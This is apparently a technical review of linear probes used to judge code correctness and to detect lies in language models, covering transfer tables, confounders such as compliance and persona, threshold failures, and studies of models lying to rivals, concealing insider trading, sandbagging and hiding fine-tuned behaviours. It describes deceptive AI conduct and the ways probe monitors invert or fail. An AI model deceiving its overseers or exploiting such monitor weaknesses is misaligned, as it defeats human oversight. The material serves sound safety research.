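*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested two recent models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, on code the models had written. Each model was asked whether a program was correct and answered "Yes" or "No". Linear probes took the activations just before that answer as input. One set of probes predicted whether the program passed its tests, and another predicted whether the model's answer was right.

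They moved the probes between Python, C++ and Java, and between the benchmarks LiveCodeBench (competition problems) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks that use software libraries). The table compares the probes' AUROCs with those of the model's output probability.

| Model and target | Score used | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
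| Qwen, program | Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.844 | 0.656 |
| Qwen, program | Output probability | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.815 | 0.650 |
| Qwen, verdict | Probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.699 | 0.480 |
| Qwen, verdict | Output probability | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.672 | 0.552 |
| gpt-oss, program | Probe | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.793 | 0.575 |
| gpt-oss, program | Output probability | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.723 | 0.648 |
| gpt-oss, verdict | Probe | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.829 | 0.478 |
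| gpt-oss, verdict | Output probability | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.569 | 0.598 |

In-domain, the two program probes score almost equally well across languages, at 0.878 and 0.859. In a new language, Qwen's probe still slightly outperforms the output probability, but gpt-oss's probe no longer does.

Problem difficulty accounted for most of the transfer. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64 in a new language. A probe applied to the last token of the problem, before Qwen had written any code, had an in-domain AUROC of 0.891.

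The verdict probes may fail between benchmarks because how reliable a "Yes" or "No" verdict is depends on the benchmark. In one of the data splits, Qwen's "Yes" verdicts on LiveCodeBench were correct 76% of the time and its "No" verdicts 74%. On BigCodeBench the model approved too many faulty programs, so "Yes" was correct only 46% of the time and "No" 74%. These percentages are calculated from the pass rates, approval rates and verdict accuracy that Campos and colleagues report. A score based only on whether the verdict was "No" would have an AUROC of about 0.61 on BigCodeBench and 0.48 on LiveCodeBench. The probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.639 there and 0.516 on LiveCodeBench, so it may have learned little beyond the verdict.

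Restricting the probe to part of the activations sometimes helped. Campos and colleagues searched for six dimensions that control the model's verdict, meaning that copying their values from one run into another changes the answer accordingly. On Qwen, a verdict probe restricted to these dimensions scored 0.728 in a new language, against 0.668 for the ordinary probe. Random sets of six dimensions did no better than the ordinary probe, so the gain didn't come from having fewer dimensions. On gpt-oss, the restricted probe didn't reliably beat the best ordinary method.

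### Building and reading a transfer table

1. Choose at least two datasets that need the same skill, two that need different skills, and one as close as possible to the intended use. Give them all the same kind of label, because a drop from statement truth to answer correctness is a change of target as well as of subject.

2. Vary the prompt template between and within datasets. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for every transfer between lies about geography, science and history in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but notes that the probe may have learned the structure of the prompts that produced the lies.

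3. Train one probe per dataset with equal numbers of examples, and choose its layer without using the datasets it will be tested on. Put training datasets in rows and test datasets in columns. Report plain AUROCs with intervals, and never replace an AUROC by 1 minus its value.

4. Add three more rows: a probe trained on every dataset except the one in the column, a probe trained on all of them, and the model's output probability. The invented table below shows what they add.

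| Trained on | Trivia | Science | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Science | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Arithmetic | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| The other two datasets | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| All three datasets | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| None (output probability) | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

5. Read down each column, so that the test examples stay the same. In the science column, the trivia probe beats the output probability by 0.10, so it carries over something that the output doesn't already provide. In the arithmetic column, its 0.35 is an inversion, and the next step is to find a property that agrees with correctness in trivia but not in arithmetic. An average over the row would hide this.

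6. Use the row for the other two datasets to judge how the probe will do on a new subject. Here the joint probe's 0.87 on arithmetic depends on having arithmetic in the training data, since the score without it is 0.43. The joint probe is a sensible choice for these three subjects, but the table gives no reason to trust it on a fourth that is unlike them.

7. Where transfer fails, refit on the new dataset and correlate the old and new probes' scores on it. If you also report the ordinary cosine, compare it with the cosine between two probes trained on separate halves of one dataset. If the halves reach only 0.5, a cosine of 0.4 between datasets means little.

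8. Check the cut-off as well as the ranking. Azizian and colleagues wanted their probes to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. With the default cut-off, the probes accepted 34% on average, but at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A stricter method of setting the cut-off lowered the average to 9%, but the probes then recognised only 24% of the correct answers.

9. Repeat the whole table for each model under comparison, with the same datasets and splits, and compare the models cell by cell.

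## Separating truth from compliance, likelihood and persona

When a probe fails on a new subject, many properties of the text have changed at once, so the failure doesn't show which of them the probe had learned. A more direct test keeps the subject fixed and uses examples where truth and a suspected confounder would give different labels.

In chat models, truth has at least three confounders. If a user asks an assistant for the capital of France, "Paris" is the true answer, but it is also the most probable answer, the one the instructions call for, and the one that fits the beliefs of the model's persona (the character it is playing, normally a helpful assistant). These four properties always agree in most training sets, so a probe may learn any of them or a mixture.

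The two-feature calculation applies here with c = +1 for an answer that follows the instructions and −1 for one that breaks them. When c equals y throughout the training data, a mass-mean probe works on answers to instructions that demand a falsehood only if the truth strength a exceeds the compliance strength b. The same training data can therefore produce a probe that tracks truth on one model and compliance on another.

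Several confounders can also add up. Suppose compliance, likelihood and persona belief have strengths b₁, b₂ and b₃ along perpendicular directions, and all agree with truth in training. If all three disagree with truth in the test, the gap between the average scores of true and false answers is

4(a² − b₁² − b₂² − b₃²).

If only compliance disagrees with truth, and likelihood and persona are the same for true and false answers, the gap is 4(a² − b₁²). A probe can therefore pass a separate test for each confounder and still invert when the confounders act together.

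The evidence that this happens in real models is indirect, because none of the studies below measured a and b in several models and then predicted which probes would invert. Theory supports the general idea. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) proves that a linear classifier with the widest margin can depend more on a shortcut than on the feature that always predicts the label. This happens when the shortcut has a large enough scale, the data have enough dimensions and few enough training examples contradict the shortcut. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports a similar effect in vision models, which relied on different features when the researchers made some easier to extract.

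### Both answers under one persona

Von Klinski and colleagues used 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions, each in a short sentence, once as a helpful assistant and once in character. The team kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as an assistant and falsely in character, so missing knowledge can't explain a probe's failure.

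Von Klinski and colleagues counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an assistant. Cooney notes, however, that a role-play prompt may make a model sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case it would not be lying. A probe that follows the character's beliefs therefore fails by von Klinski and colleagues' definition but not necessarily by Cooney's.

In the original data, the system prompt reveals the label, because every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a character prompt. The shared-persona test removes this clue by placing both answers after the same character prompt. The true answer then breaks the instructions, contradicts the character and is less probable than the false one, so a probe that relied on any of these three confounders instead of truth would pick the false answer.

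Three more tests target one confounder each:

- Likelihood: the model sees a long quiz in which false answers earn points and most earlier answers are false. In the next round, the false answer is more probable than the true one in every test example.
- Persona belief: the prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her.
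- Compliance: the prompt demands a number in square brackets. The true answer has the right number in round brackets, and the false answer has a wrong number in square brackets. In half the examples the two kinds of bracket swap roles.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. It includes some of the earlier probes, which are named by their training data. "Own prompt" means each answer follows the prompt that produced it.

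| Probe | Own prompt | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
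| DolusChat (honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The instruction probe's low shared-persona score follows from its training data, in which every reply is a true statement and only the preceding instruction varies. The probe can therefore score well when true and false answers have different prompts, but it has little signal for telling them apart when the prompt is the same.

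The shared-persona test also gives the model text it would not have written in that context, which might disturb a probe for reasons unrelated to truth. As a control, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the assistant prompt. One of the two answers was again out of place, but the follow-up probe scored 0.991 and the instruction probe 0.819, so unnatural text alone doesn't explain the failures.

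### The same training data on three models

The failures also occurred on both Gemma models, but often in different probes.

| Probe | Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, in chat format | Shared persona | 0.885 | 0.668 | 0.215 |
| | Persona belief | 0.791 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| | Compliance | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| Follow-up question | Shared persona | 0.328 | 0.595 | 0.171 |
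| | Compliance | 0.141 | 0.625 | 0.990 |
| DolusChat | Shared persona | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.955 |
| | Compliance | 0.032 | 0.989 | 0.355 |
| New probe | Shared persona | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.988 |
| | Compliance | 1.000 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

The statement probe gives the cleanest comparison because its training sentences were the same for all three models. On the persona-belief test, it was perfect on Gemma 4 and completely inverted on Gemma 3. The two-feature calculation predicts this kind of difference when one model encodes the confounder more strongly than truth and another does not.

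The size of the difference may be misleading, though. The persona-belief test has only 200 examples, all worded nearly the same way. This leaves little noise, so a small change in the balance between two features can move the AUROC from 0 to 1. Von Klinski and colleagues also chose the layer separately for each model, and changing the layer can by itself invert a probe.

The follow-up probe on Gemma 4 passed all three confounder tests, scoring 1.000 on both likelihood and persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but it scored only 0.171 with a shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain to be found. The three known confounders could also produce this result together. With a = 4.2, a strength of 2.7 for each confounder and noise of variance 1, the calculated AUROC is 0.99 when one confounder conflicts with truth and 0.17 when all three do.

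A more specific possible explanation is that the model answers the follow-up question in character. The probe reads the model's "Yes" or "No" to "Did you lie?", and a model still playing a flat-earther may say that the statement about a round Earth was the lie. On Llama, the same probe's score rose from 0.328 to 0.991 when the assistant prompt replaced the character prompt, as we would expect if the model had been answering in character.

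A probe's score on the compliance test is a poor predictor of its score on the shared-persona test. Von Klinski and colleagues ran nine earlier probes, counting the chat version of the statement probe, on three models. Of these 27 combinations, 19 had an AUROC below 0.5 on compliance, but 12 of those 19 scored above 0.5 with a shared persona. Obeying a rule about brackets may be too different from staying in character for one test to predict the other.

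### Training on answers that break the instructions

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on the same plain and negated statements as the statement probe, but a third of its training data consists of questions with a forced answer. For example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both "Yes" and "No" as replies and labels "Yes" as true. In all three models, the false reply that obeys the instruction had more than 99% of the two replies' combined probability, so the true reply in these examples is less likely as well as non-compliant.

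In the two-feature calculation, c now equals −y in a third of the examples. The mass-mean weights become 2(a·u + b·v/3), and the gap on conflicts is 4(a² − b²/3). The mass-mean probe inverts only if b is more than 1.73 times a. The new probe is logistic and can reduce the weight on compliance further, because classifying by compliance would mislabel a third of the training data.

To find out which change mattered, the team altered the old bare-sentence probe one step at a time on Llama. Reading the marker that closes the turn, instead of the last word, raised its AUROC with own prompts from 0.628 to 0.900. Putting the training sentences in chat format then made almost no difference (0.899), so the earlier gap between these two probes came from the choice of token. The AUROC on compliance stayed below 0.2 after both steps, then rose to 1.000 when the team added the forced answers.

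The perfect scores on compliance and likelihood are weak evidence of general robustness, because the training data include the same kinds of conflict. The shared-persona results are stronger evidence, because the new probe never saw these characters in training. But it did worse on fictional worlds, with an AUROC of 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. On Gemma 3, the DolusChat probe also averaged slightly higher than the new probe.

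Adding instruction conflicts to the training data helped von Klinski and colleagues' probe, but they tested only single questions after a short character prompt. Lampinen and colleagues tried nearly the same remedy, adding opposite-day examples to their training data, and a long role-play still reversed their probe's scores. Researchers therefore have no reason yet to expect the remedy to work in long conversations.

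### What a persona changes

A reversed score in role-play could mean that the model's own estimate of what is true has changed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this by having Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B play historical characters. They used false statements that the character would have believed, such as a claim about the luminiferous aether for Darwin, and false statements that the character would have rejected. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

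Fine-tuning Llama to speak as a character raised the score of falsehoods that the character believed by only 0.05, while training that made the model broadly harmful raised the score of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. The characters still had some effect, since the falsehoods they believed kept higher scores than those they would have rejected.

Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's turn, so they measured how the model represents a claim made by someone else. Von Klinski and colleagues measured the model's own answers. Their statement probe performed well on Llama (0.885) but inverted on Gemma 4. The small effect Sturgeon and colleagues found may therefore not extend to other models.

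Personas can also be used to build a lie detector. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's average activation when playing honest characters from its average when playing deceptive ones, and used the difference to detect lies. The detector used no labelled lies and had a mean AUROC of 0.899 on Llama 3.3 70B, 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.762 on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, but only 0.441 on Qwen2.5-72B.

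On Qwen, the new direction transferred worse than ordinary probes trained on single datasets, even after Al Zami and colleagues changed the prompts to improve Qwen's role-playing. Poor role-playing had been an obvious explanation, since a judge model initially rated only 28% of Qwen's replies as fully in role. The new prompts raised this to 69%, about the same as Llama, and Al Zami and colleagues left open why the direction still transferred worse.

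They also found a confounder in the wording of lies. In one dataset, the models claim not to know the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies with honest replies using only responses that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Their three main persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721 on these replies. These scores did not clearly beat random directions, since one random direction in forty scored at least 0.733. A direction built from questions the model could or couldn't answer did better, at 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral. It barely beat the random directions on Qwen and did not beat them on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies.

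### Allies and rivals

Jayabahu's ally-and-rival game separates truth from compliance exactly. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true value of a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. In the main version, each prompt also gives a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so the probe can't succeed by reading a fixed output letter.

In ally rounds, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe on those rounds to predict one is the same as training it to predict the other.

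In rival rounds, the two labels are always opposite. Whenever the probe ranks a pair of rounds correctly for the true bit, it ranks them wrongly for the prescribed answer. Therefore

AUROC (prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC (true bit).

A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit has one of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels alone, so we learn nothing about the model by confirming it.

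Jayabahu then trained probes on ally and rival rounds together, with the true bit as the label. The table compares these probes with probes trained only on ally rounds, at the final layer and on held-out rival rounds.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-only probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained by reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
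| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward, larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward, original settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained by reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed only | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |

The true bit was linearly readable in every case. The mixed probe was also trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled rival rounds, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of the gain came from separating the labels. Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probe's scores on held-out ally rounds, so it's unclear whether one probe works equally well on ally and rival rounds.

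The two Llama runs share a base model, a task and code. They differ only in training step size and batch size, yet their ally-only probes scored 0.056 and 0.815. The first model learned to give rivals the opposite of the true bit, so a probe that follows the planned answer inverts. The second learned to give rivals the same answer in every round, which was right about half the time by chance. Because that planned answer never varies, it can't reverse the probe's ranking.

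Two models with the same pretraining can therefore give opposite probe results because they learned different behaviour. The evidence for this pair is limited to one run for each probe score. Another record of the second configuration lists 0.881 instead of 0.815, and the records don't include a reason for the difference.

Every final-layer probe inverted in runs where the model answered at least 98% of allies truthfully and lied to at least 99% of rivals. The rate of lying alone does not predict inversion. An instructed Mistral-7B lied to every rival, but its probe still scored 0.970, perhaps because the model told allies the truth only 53% of the time.

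The inversion also depends on the layer. In one Gemma run, the ally-only probe fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27. In every inverted case Jayabahu plotted, the probe had been perfect at some earlier layer. An earlier layer may therefore be better for detecting truth, while the final layer is closer to the answer the model is about to give.

### Obedient models make the labels harder to separate

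Many lie detectors use a similar design, with one prompt that tells the model to be honest and another that tells it to deceive. The training label records which prompt the model received, although the researcher wants to know whether the model lied. With equal numbers of both prompts, Jayabahu shows that the two labels agree at the rate

½[(1 − h) + d],

where h is the share of lies under the honest prompt and d the share under the deceptive one.

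With one such pair of prompts, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B never lied under the honest prompt (h = 0) and always lied under the deceptive one (d = 1), so the labels for lying and instruction agreed completely. Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest prompt and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so its labels agreed 78.5% of the time. Researchers can therefore use these prompts to partly separate lying from instruction in Llama, but not in the other two models. If the labels agree 95% of the time, a researcher needs about 500 examples to expect 25 disagreements.

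### Truth stated in the prompt

Jayabahu's main game puts the true bit in the system prompt. A probe that recovers it may only be reading a stored copy of the input, so its perfect score doesn't show that the model keeps track of truth in general.

In another version, the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, such as the lengths of two queues, under a rule that changes between prompts. On an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. When the bit was stated, the probe could read it by layer 4. This difference is evidence against simple copying. A frozen probe also scored 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onward on question templates not used in its training.

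But this model answered only 73% of ally rounds correctly and lied in only 55% of rival rounds. Three attempts to train a model by reward to play this version failed, so Jayabahu could not test whether the probe also inverts completely on a consistent liar that has to infer the truth.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Refitting the probe for each condition adds another source of differences between conditions. Jayabahu tested 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals on Llama-3.1-8B, without changing the model's weights. Probes refitted on each version's ally rounds had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival rounds. A single probe, trained on one version and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14.

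The refitted and frozen probes differed most on the strictest prompt, which told the model to lie to every rival without exception. On that prompt, as reported earlier, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. On a slightly milder prompt without the words about exceptions, the refitted probe scored 1.000. Someone who refitted the probe for every prompt could easily mistake the difference between the refitted scores for a change in what the model represents.

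The two-feature calculation describes a possible cause. Many directions separate the ally rounds perfectly, and small changes in the activations can lead the fitting procedure to choose one with more weight on the prescribed answer. Jayabahu did not test other fitting methods, so it is unknown how often a mass-mean probe would show the same jump.

A refitted probe sometimes works better than a frozen one. When Jayabahu froze mixed probes from the game with a stated bit and applied them to the game with an inferred bit, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe can also follow the model's answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) froze a probe after the first turn of conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and found that the probe's later scores moved with the answer the model kept.

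Ravulapalli and Chadha compared frozen and refitted probes while reinforcement learning on code changed a model's weights. On their task of matching items with assigned jobs, accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 with a frozen probe and to 0.792 with a refitted one. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, but the rest could be due to missing information or to information in a form that linear probes read less well.

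Realigning the new activations with the old ones can work better. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that realignment restored drifted probes in all nine cases tested. Rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift, so the activations had also stretched along some directions.

How well a frozen probe transfers between models depends on what it detects and at which token. *Social Priors* (2026) trained a truth probe on Qwen3-32B that, without refitting, reached AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00 on held-out statements in 15 models. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that base-model probes for who wrote a text transferred well at the text itself but less well at the token where the model forms its answer.

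### Disagreement tests for a new model

Run these tests before concluding that a model lacks a truth representation.

1. Use only facts that the model reliably knows. Check its behaviour in the deceptive condition separately for each true answer. A rate of 50% lies may mean that the model always gives the same answer.

2. For every training example, record whether the answer is true, whether the instructions ask for it, whether it is more probable than the alternative, and whether the persona would believe it. If any of these agrees with truth in all examples, add cases where it doesn't.

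3. Build one test for each confounder in which it opposes truth and the others stay as constant as possible. Measure the probabilities of both answers to confirm that the likelihood test works as intended.

4. Put true and false answers after the same persona prompt, so that all the confounders oppose truth together. Repeat with a neutral prompt for both answers. If the probe fails only with the persona, inserted text alone is not to blame.

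5. Compare lies and honest replies with identical wording, and score at least 1,000 random directions on the same examples. Train a classifier on the wording alone as well. When *How High Is 0.6?* trained such a classifier on "larger than" sentences and tested it on "smaller than" ones, it got every answer wrong. The published LLaMA-2-13B probe was right 7% of the time, so wording alone could account for its inversion.

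6. If the AUROC is well below 0.5, retrain on a mixture in which truth sometimes disagrees with each confounder, using the same number of examples as before, and test on new prompt templates. Reversing the sign of the old probe would only make it fail on the ordinary cases.

7. When comparing a frozen probe with a refitted one, refit several times on different samples, because two probes with perfect validation scores can still rank conflicts in opposite orders.

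8. Repeat the tests at every layer, and include questions whose answers the model must work out. If the prompt states the answer, a good score may come from a copy of it.

9. If the retrained probe stays near 0.5 at every layer on facts the model knows, and more training examples don't help, conclude that this kind of linear probe can't read truth there. A nonlinear probe or a different token may still recover it.

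## Deciding whether a probe can monitor a given model

A probe that passes the disagreement tests can score a model's lies differently from its honest answers, but a monitor also has to flag or pass each response individually by comparing its score with a fixed threshold. Nearly all the responses it scores are honest, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false flags. Developers also replace their models regularly, so a threshold chosen on one model soon has to work on another.

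### What a flag is worth

Suppose a model writes 100,000 responses and 1% of them are lies, meaning that they contradict the answers it gives when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood. A probe that detects 60% of the lies and gives false alarms on 1% of honest responses raises 600 correct flags and 990 false ones, so only 38% of its flags are correct. The table shows what can happen with a new model.

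| Model | Detection | False alarms | Lies caught | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 1% | 600 | 990 | 38% |
| New model, weaker signal | 20% | 1% | 200 | 990 | 17% |
| New model, threshold out of place | 60% | 5% | 600 | 4,950 | 11% |
| New model, both problems | 20% | 5% | 200 | 4,950 | 4% |

With π for the share of lies, t for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

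right flags / wrong flags = [π / (1 − π)] · (t / f).

When 1% of responses are lies, there are 99 honest responses for every lie, so a probe's detection rate must be 99 times its false-alarm rate for half of its flags to be correct.

The weaker signal in the second row is hard to notice in use, whereas false alarms fill the review queue immediately. Total flags fall from 1,590 to 1,190, so an operator who watches only that number may conclude that the new model lies less. Detecting the change by reading unflagged responses takes a large sample, because a random 1,000 contain about four missed lies on the old model and eight on the new one, too small a difference to rely on.

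A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful detection rate. If lies and honest responses both have normally distributed scores with the same spread, the detection rate at 1% false alarms is

t = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33).

If a probe's scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both classes, and the threshold is set for 1% false alarms, an AUROC of 0.95 gives 50% detection, 0.90 gives 30% and 0.75 gives only 9%. AUROC also stays the same when every score shifts equally, although the error rates at a fixed threshold change. If an update raises every score by 0.68 standard deviations, false alarms go from 1% to 5% and detection rises from 60% to about 82%. When 1% of cases are positive, only 14% of the flags after that update are right.

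### Strategic deception in Llama 3.3 70B

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor of this kind on Llama 3.3 70B for strategic deception, which means misleading someone in pursuit of a goal. The scenarios included a model that hides insider trading and one that deliberately underperforms on a test (sandbagging). The main probe was the instruction probe that von Klinski and colleagues later tested on role-play, with scores averaged over the response tokens. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

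They also reported detecting at least 96% of lies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest responses. Cooney could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled over all the honest responses, although the monitor scores whole responses. With the threshold set on whole responses, the share of lies detected on the role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

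Pooling tokens can set the threshold too low when responses differ in length. For example, a set of 100 honest responses might contain 98 with 100 tokens each and low scores, and two with five tokens each and high scores. The two short responses supply only 0.1% of the tokens, so they barely affect the 99th percentile of the pool, but both score above it. The actual false-alarm rate is then 2% instead of the intended 1%.

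Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also built a probe from the question "Are you being deceptive?" and the replies "Yes" and "No". They chose its sign based on their results, and that sign was the opposite of the expected one. When von Klinski and colleagues applied the probe to role-play lies by the same model, its AUROC was 0.196. The correct sign can therefore differ between sets of lies, even on a single model.

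### Capability and size

Cooney tested four detectors on 31 models and found that they worked better on more capable models. Each model answered trivia questions it knew the answers to, with prompts that told it to be honest or gave it a reason to lie. Cooney trained new probes for each model and set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses. The search for probes also covered small neural networks, so the probes were not always linear. Balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of honest responses left unflagged) rose with a general capability index for all four detectors, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

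A correlation of that strength allows many exceptions. The table compares successive releases from the same developers. The instruction probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, and the follow-up probe reads the model's "Yes" or "No" answer to "Did you lie?"

| Older and newer model | Instruction probe | Follow-up probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 0.81, 0.95 | 0.78, 0.68 |
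| Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.74, 0.95 | 0.76, 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.95, 0.84 | 0.93, 0.88 |
| MiniMax-M2, MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.72, 0.83 | 0.74, 0.84 |
| Kimi-K2.5, Kimi-K2.6 | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.78, 0.73 |

The instruction probe's score fell from 0.95 to 0.84 between the two 27B Qwen models, even though Cooney refitted the probe and reset the threshold. If false alarms stay at 1%, that fall means detection drops from 91% to 69%. Upgrading Gemma improved one probe and weakened the other. Parameter count is also a poor guide to how well a probe will work, since the instruction probe scored 0.89 on Qwen3.5-4B and 0.74 on the much larger Qwen3-32B.

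More varied training data didn't remove these differences. When Cooney replaced the instruction probe's single pair of prompts with a wider set, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen3.5-27B.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* provides better evidence that size helps. Across Llama-3 models from 1B to 405B parameters and Qwen-3 models from 0.6B to 32B, larger models gave stronger detectors. The method uses the detector during preference tuning to select which responses an expensive reviewer should check. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% for 1B models to 14% for 405B models. These experiments used the DolusChat replies, so they show that size helps on one kind of lie, but not that a detector from a larger model transfers better to other kinds.

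A test of five smaller models, using Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' data, found that probes transferred poorly. The models were Llama 3 at 1B, 3B and 8B parameters and Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B. Each model had one probe for role-play, one for insider trading and one for sandbagging, all at the same relative depth as in the original study. Average AUROC on held-out examples from the training dataset ranged from 0.88 to 0.91 across models. Within the Llama family, the role-play probe's score on its own data rose with model size, from 0.863 at 1B to 0.908 at 3B and 0.936 at 8B.

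The mean AUROC across the 30 tests on a different dataset was 0.468. The role-play probes were consistently inverted on sandbagging, scoring between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five models. Without those five tests, the mean is 0.52, which is still close to chance.

The 70B model wrote all of these responses and the small models only read them, so the probes could succeed by detecting a writing style that went with the label. The datasets also differ in format, with free dialogue in role-play and multiple-choice answers in sandbagging. The results therefore don't refute the 70B figures.

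Style also explains why probes can seem to work worse on larger models. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models from 1B to 27B. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance fell sharply when the style of the text changed, and it seemed to get worse as model size increased. Probes trained on several styles averaged AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen, at both 4B and 27B. Kumar concludes that the original training data caused the apparent decline with size.

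The same experiments suggest that a single direction may not be enough for this task. One direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that used five or more dimensions recovered the signal. Probes still failed to transfer between subjects after Kumar ruled out mismatched layers as the cause.

### Three probes in a lie-detection contest

In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest, a contest to detect lies by models from three families. EleutherAI, a research group that took part, published the organisers' baseline probe scores. The table gives the scores for the first of two validation datasets.

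| Probe | Measure | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | AUROC | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 |
| | Balanced accuracy | 0.500 | 0.635 | 0.560 |
| Follow-up probe | AUROC | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 |
| | Balanced accuracy | 0.500 | 0.818 | 0.505 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | AUROC | 0.491 | 0.854 | 0.338 |
| | Balanced accuracy | 0.510 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

None of the probes worked on Nemotron, the largest of the three models. On Qwen, all three probes ranked lies well, but their thresholds were so badly placed that the "Did you lie?" probe classified no better than chance despite an AUROC of 0.854. On the second dataset, AUROCs ranged from 0.464 to 0.705 across the three probes and three models. The "Did you lie?" probe inverted on Gemma in the first dataset but had its best Gemma result, 0.705, in the second.

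After the contest, EleutherAI ran five of its own linear probes on a wider collection of datasets. Each probe worked very well on at least one dataset but was significantly inverted on at least one dataset outside its training data.

### Lies learned in training

Most of these tests prompt the model to lie. A developer would worry more about a model that learned to conceal something during training. To imitate this, Cooney fine-tuned two Qwen 27B models to hide one of seven behaviours. One version believes that the user is a woman and adapts its French grammar accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately answers mathematics questions incorrectly when they are in English.

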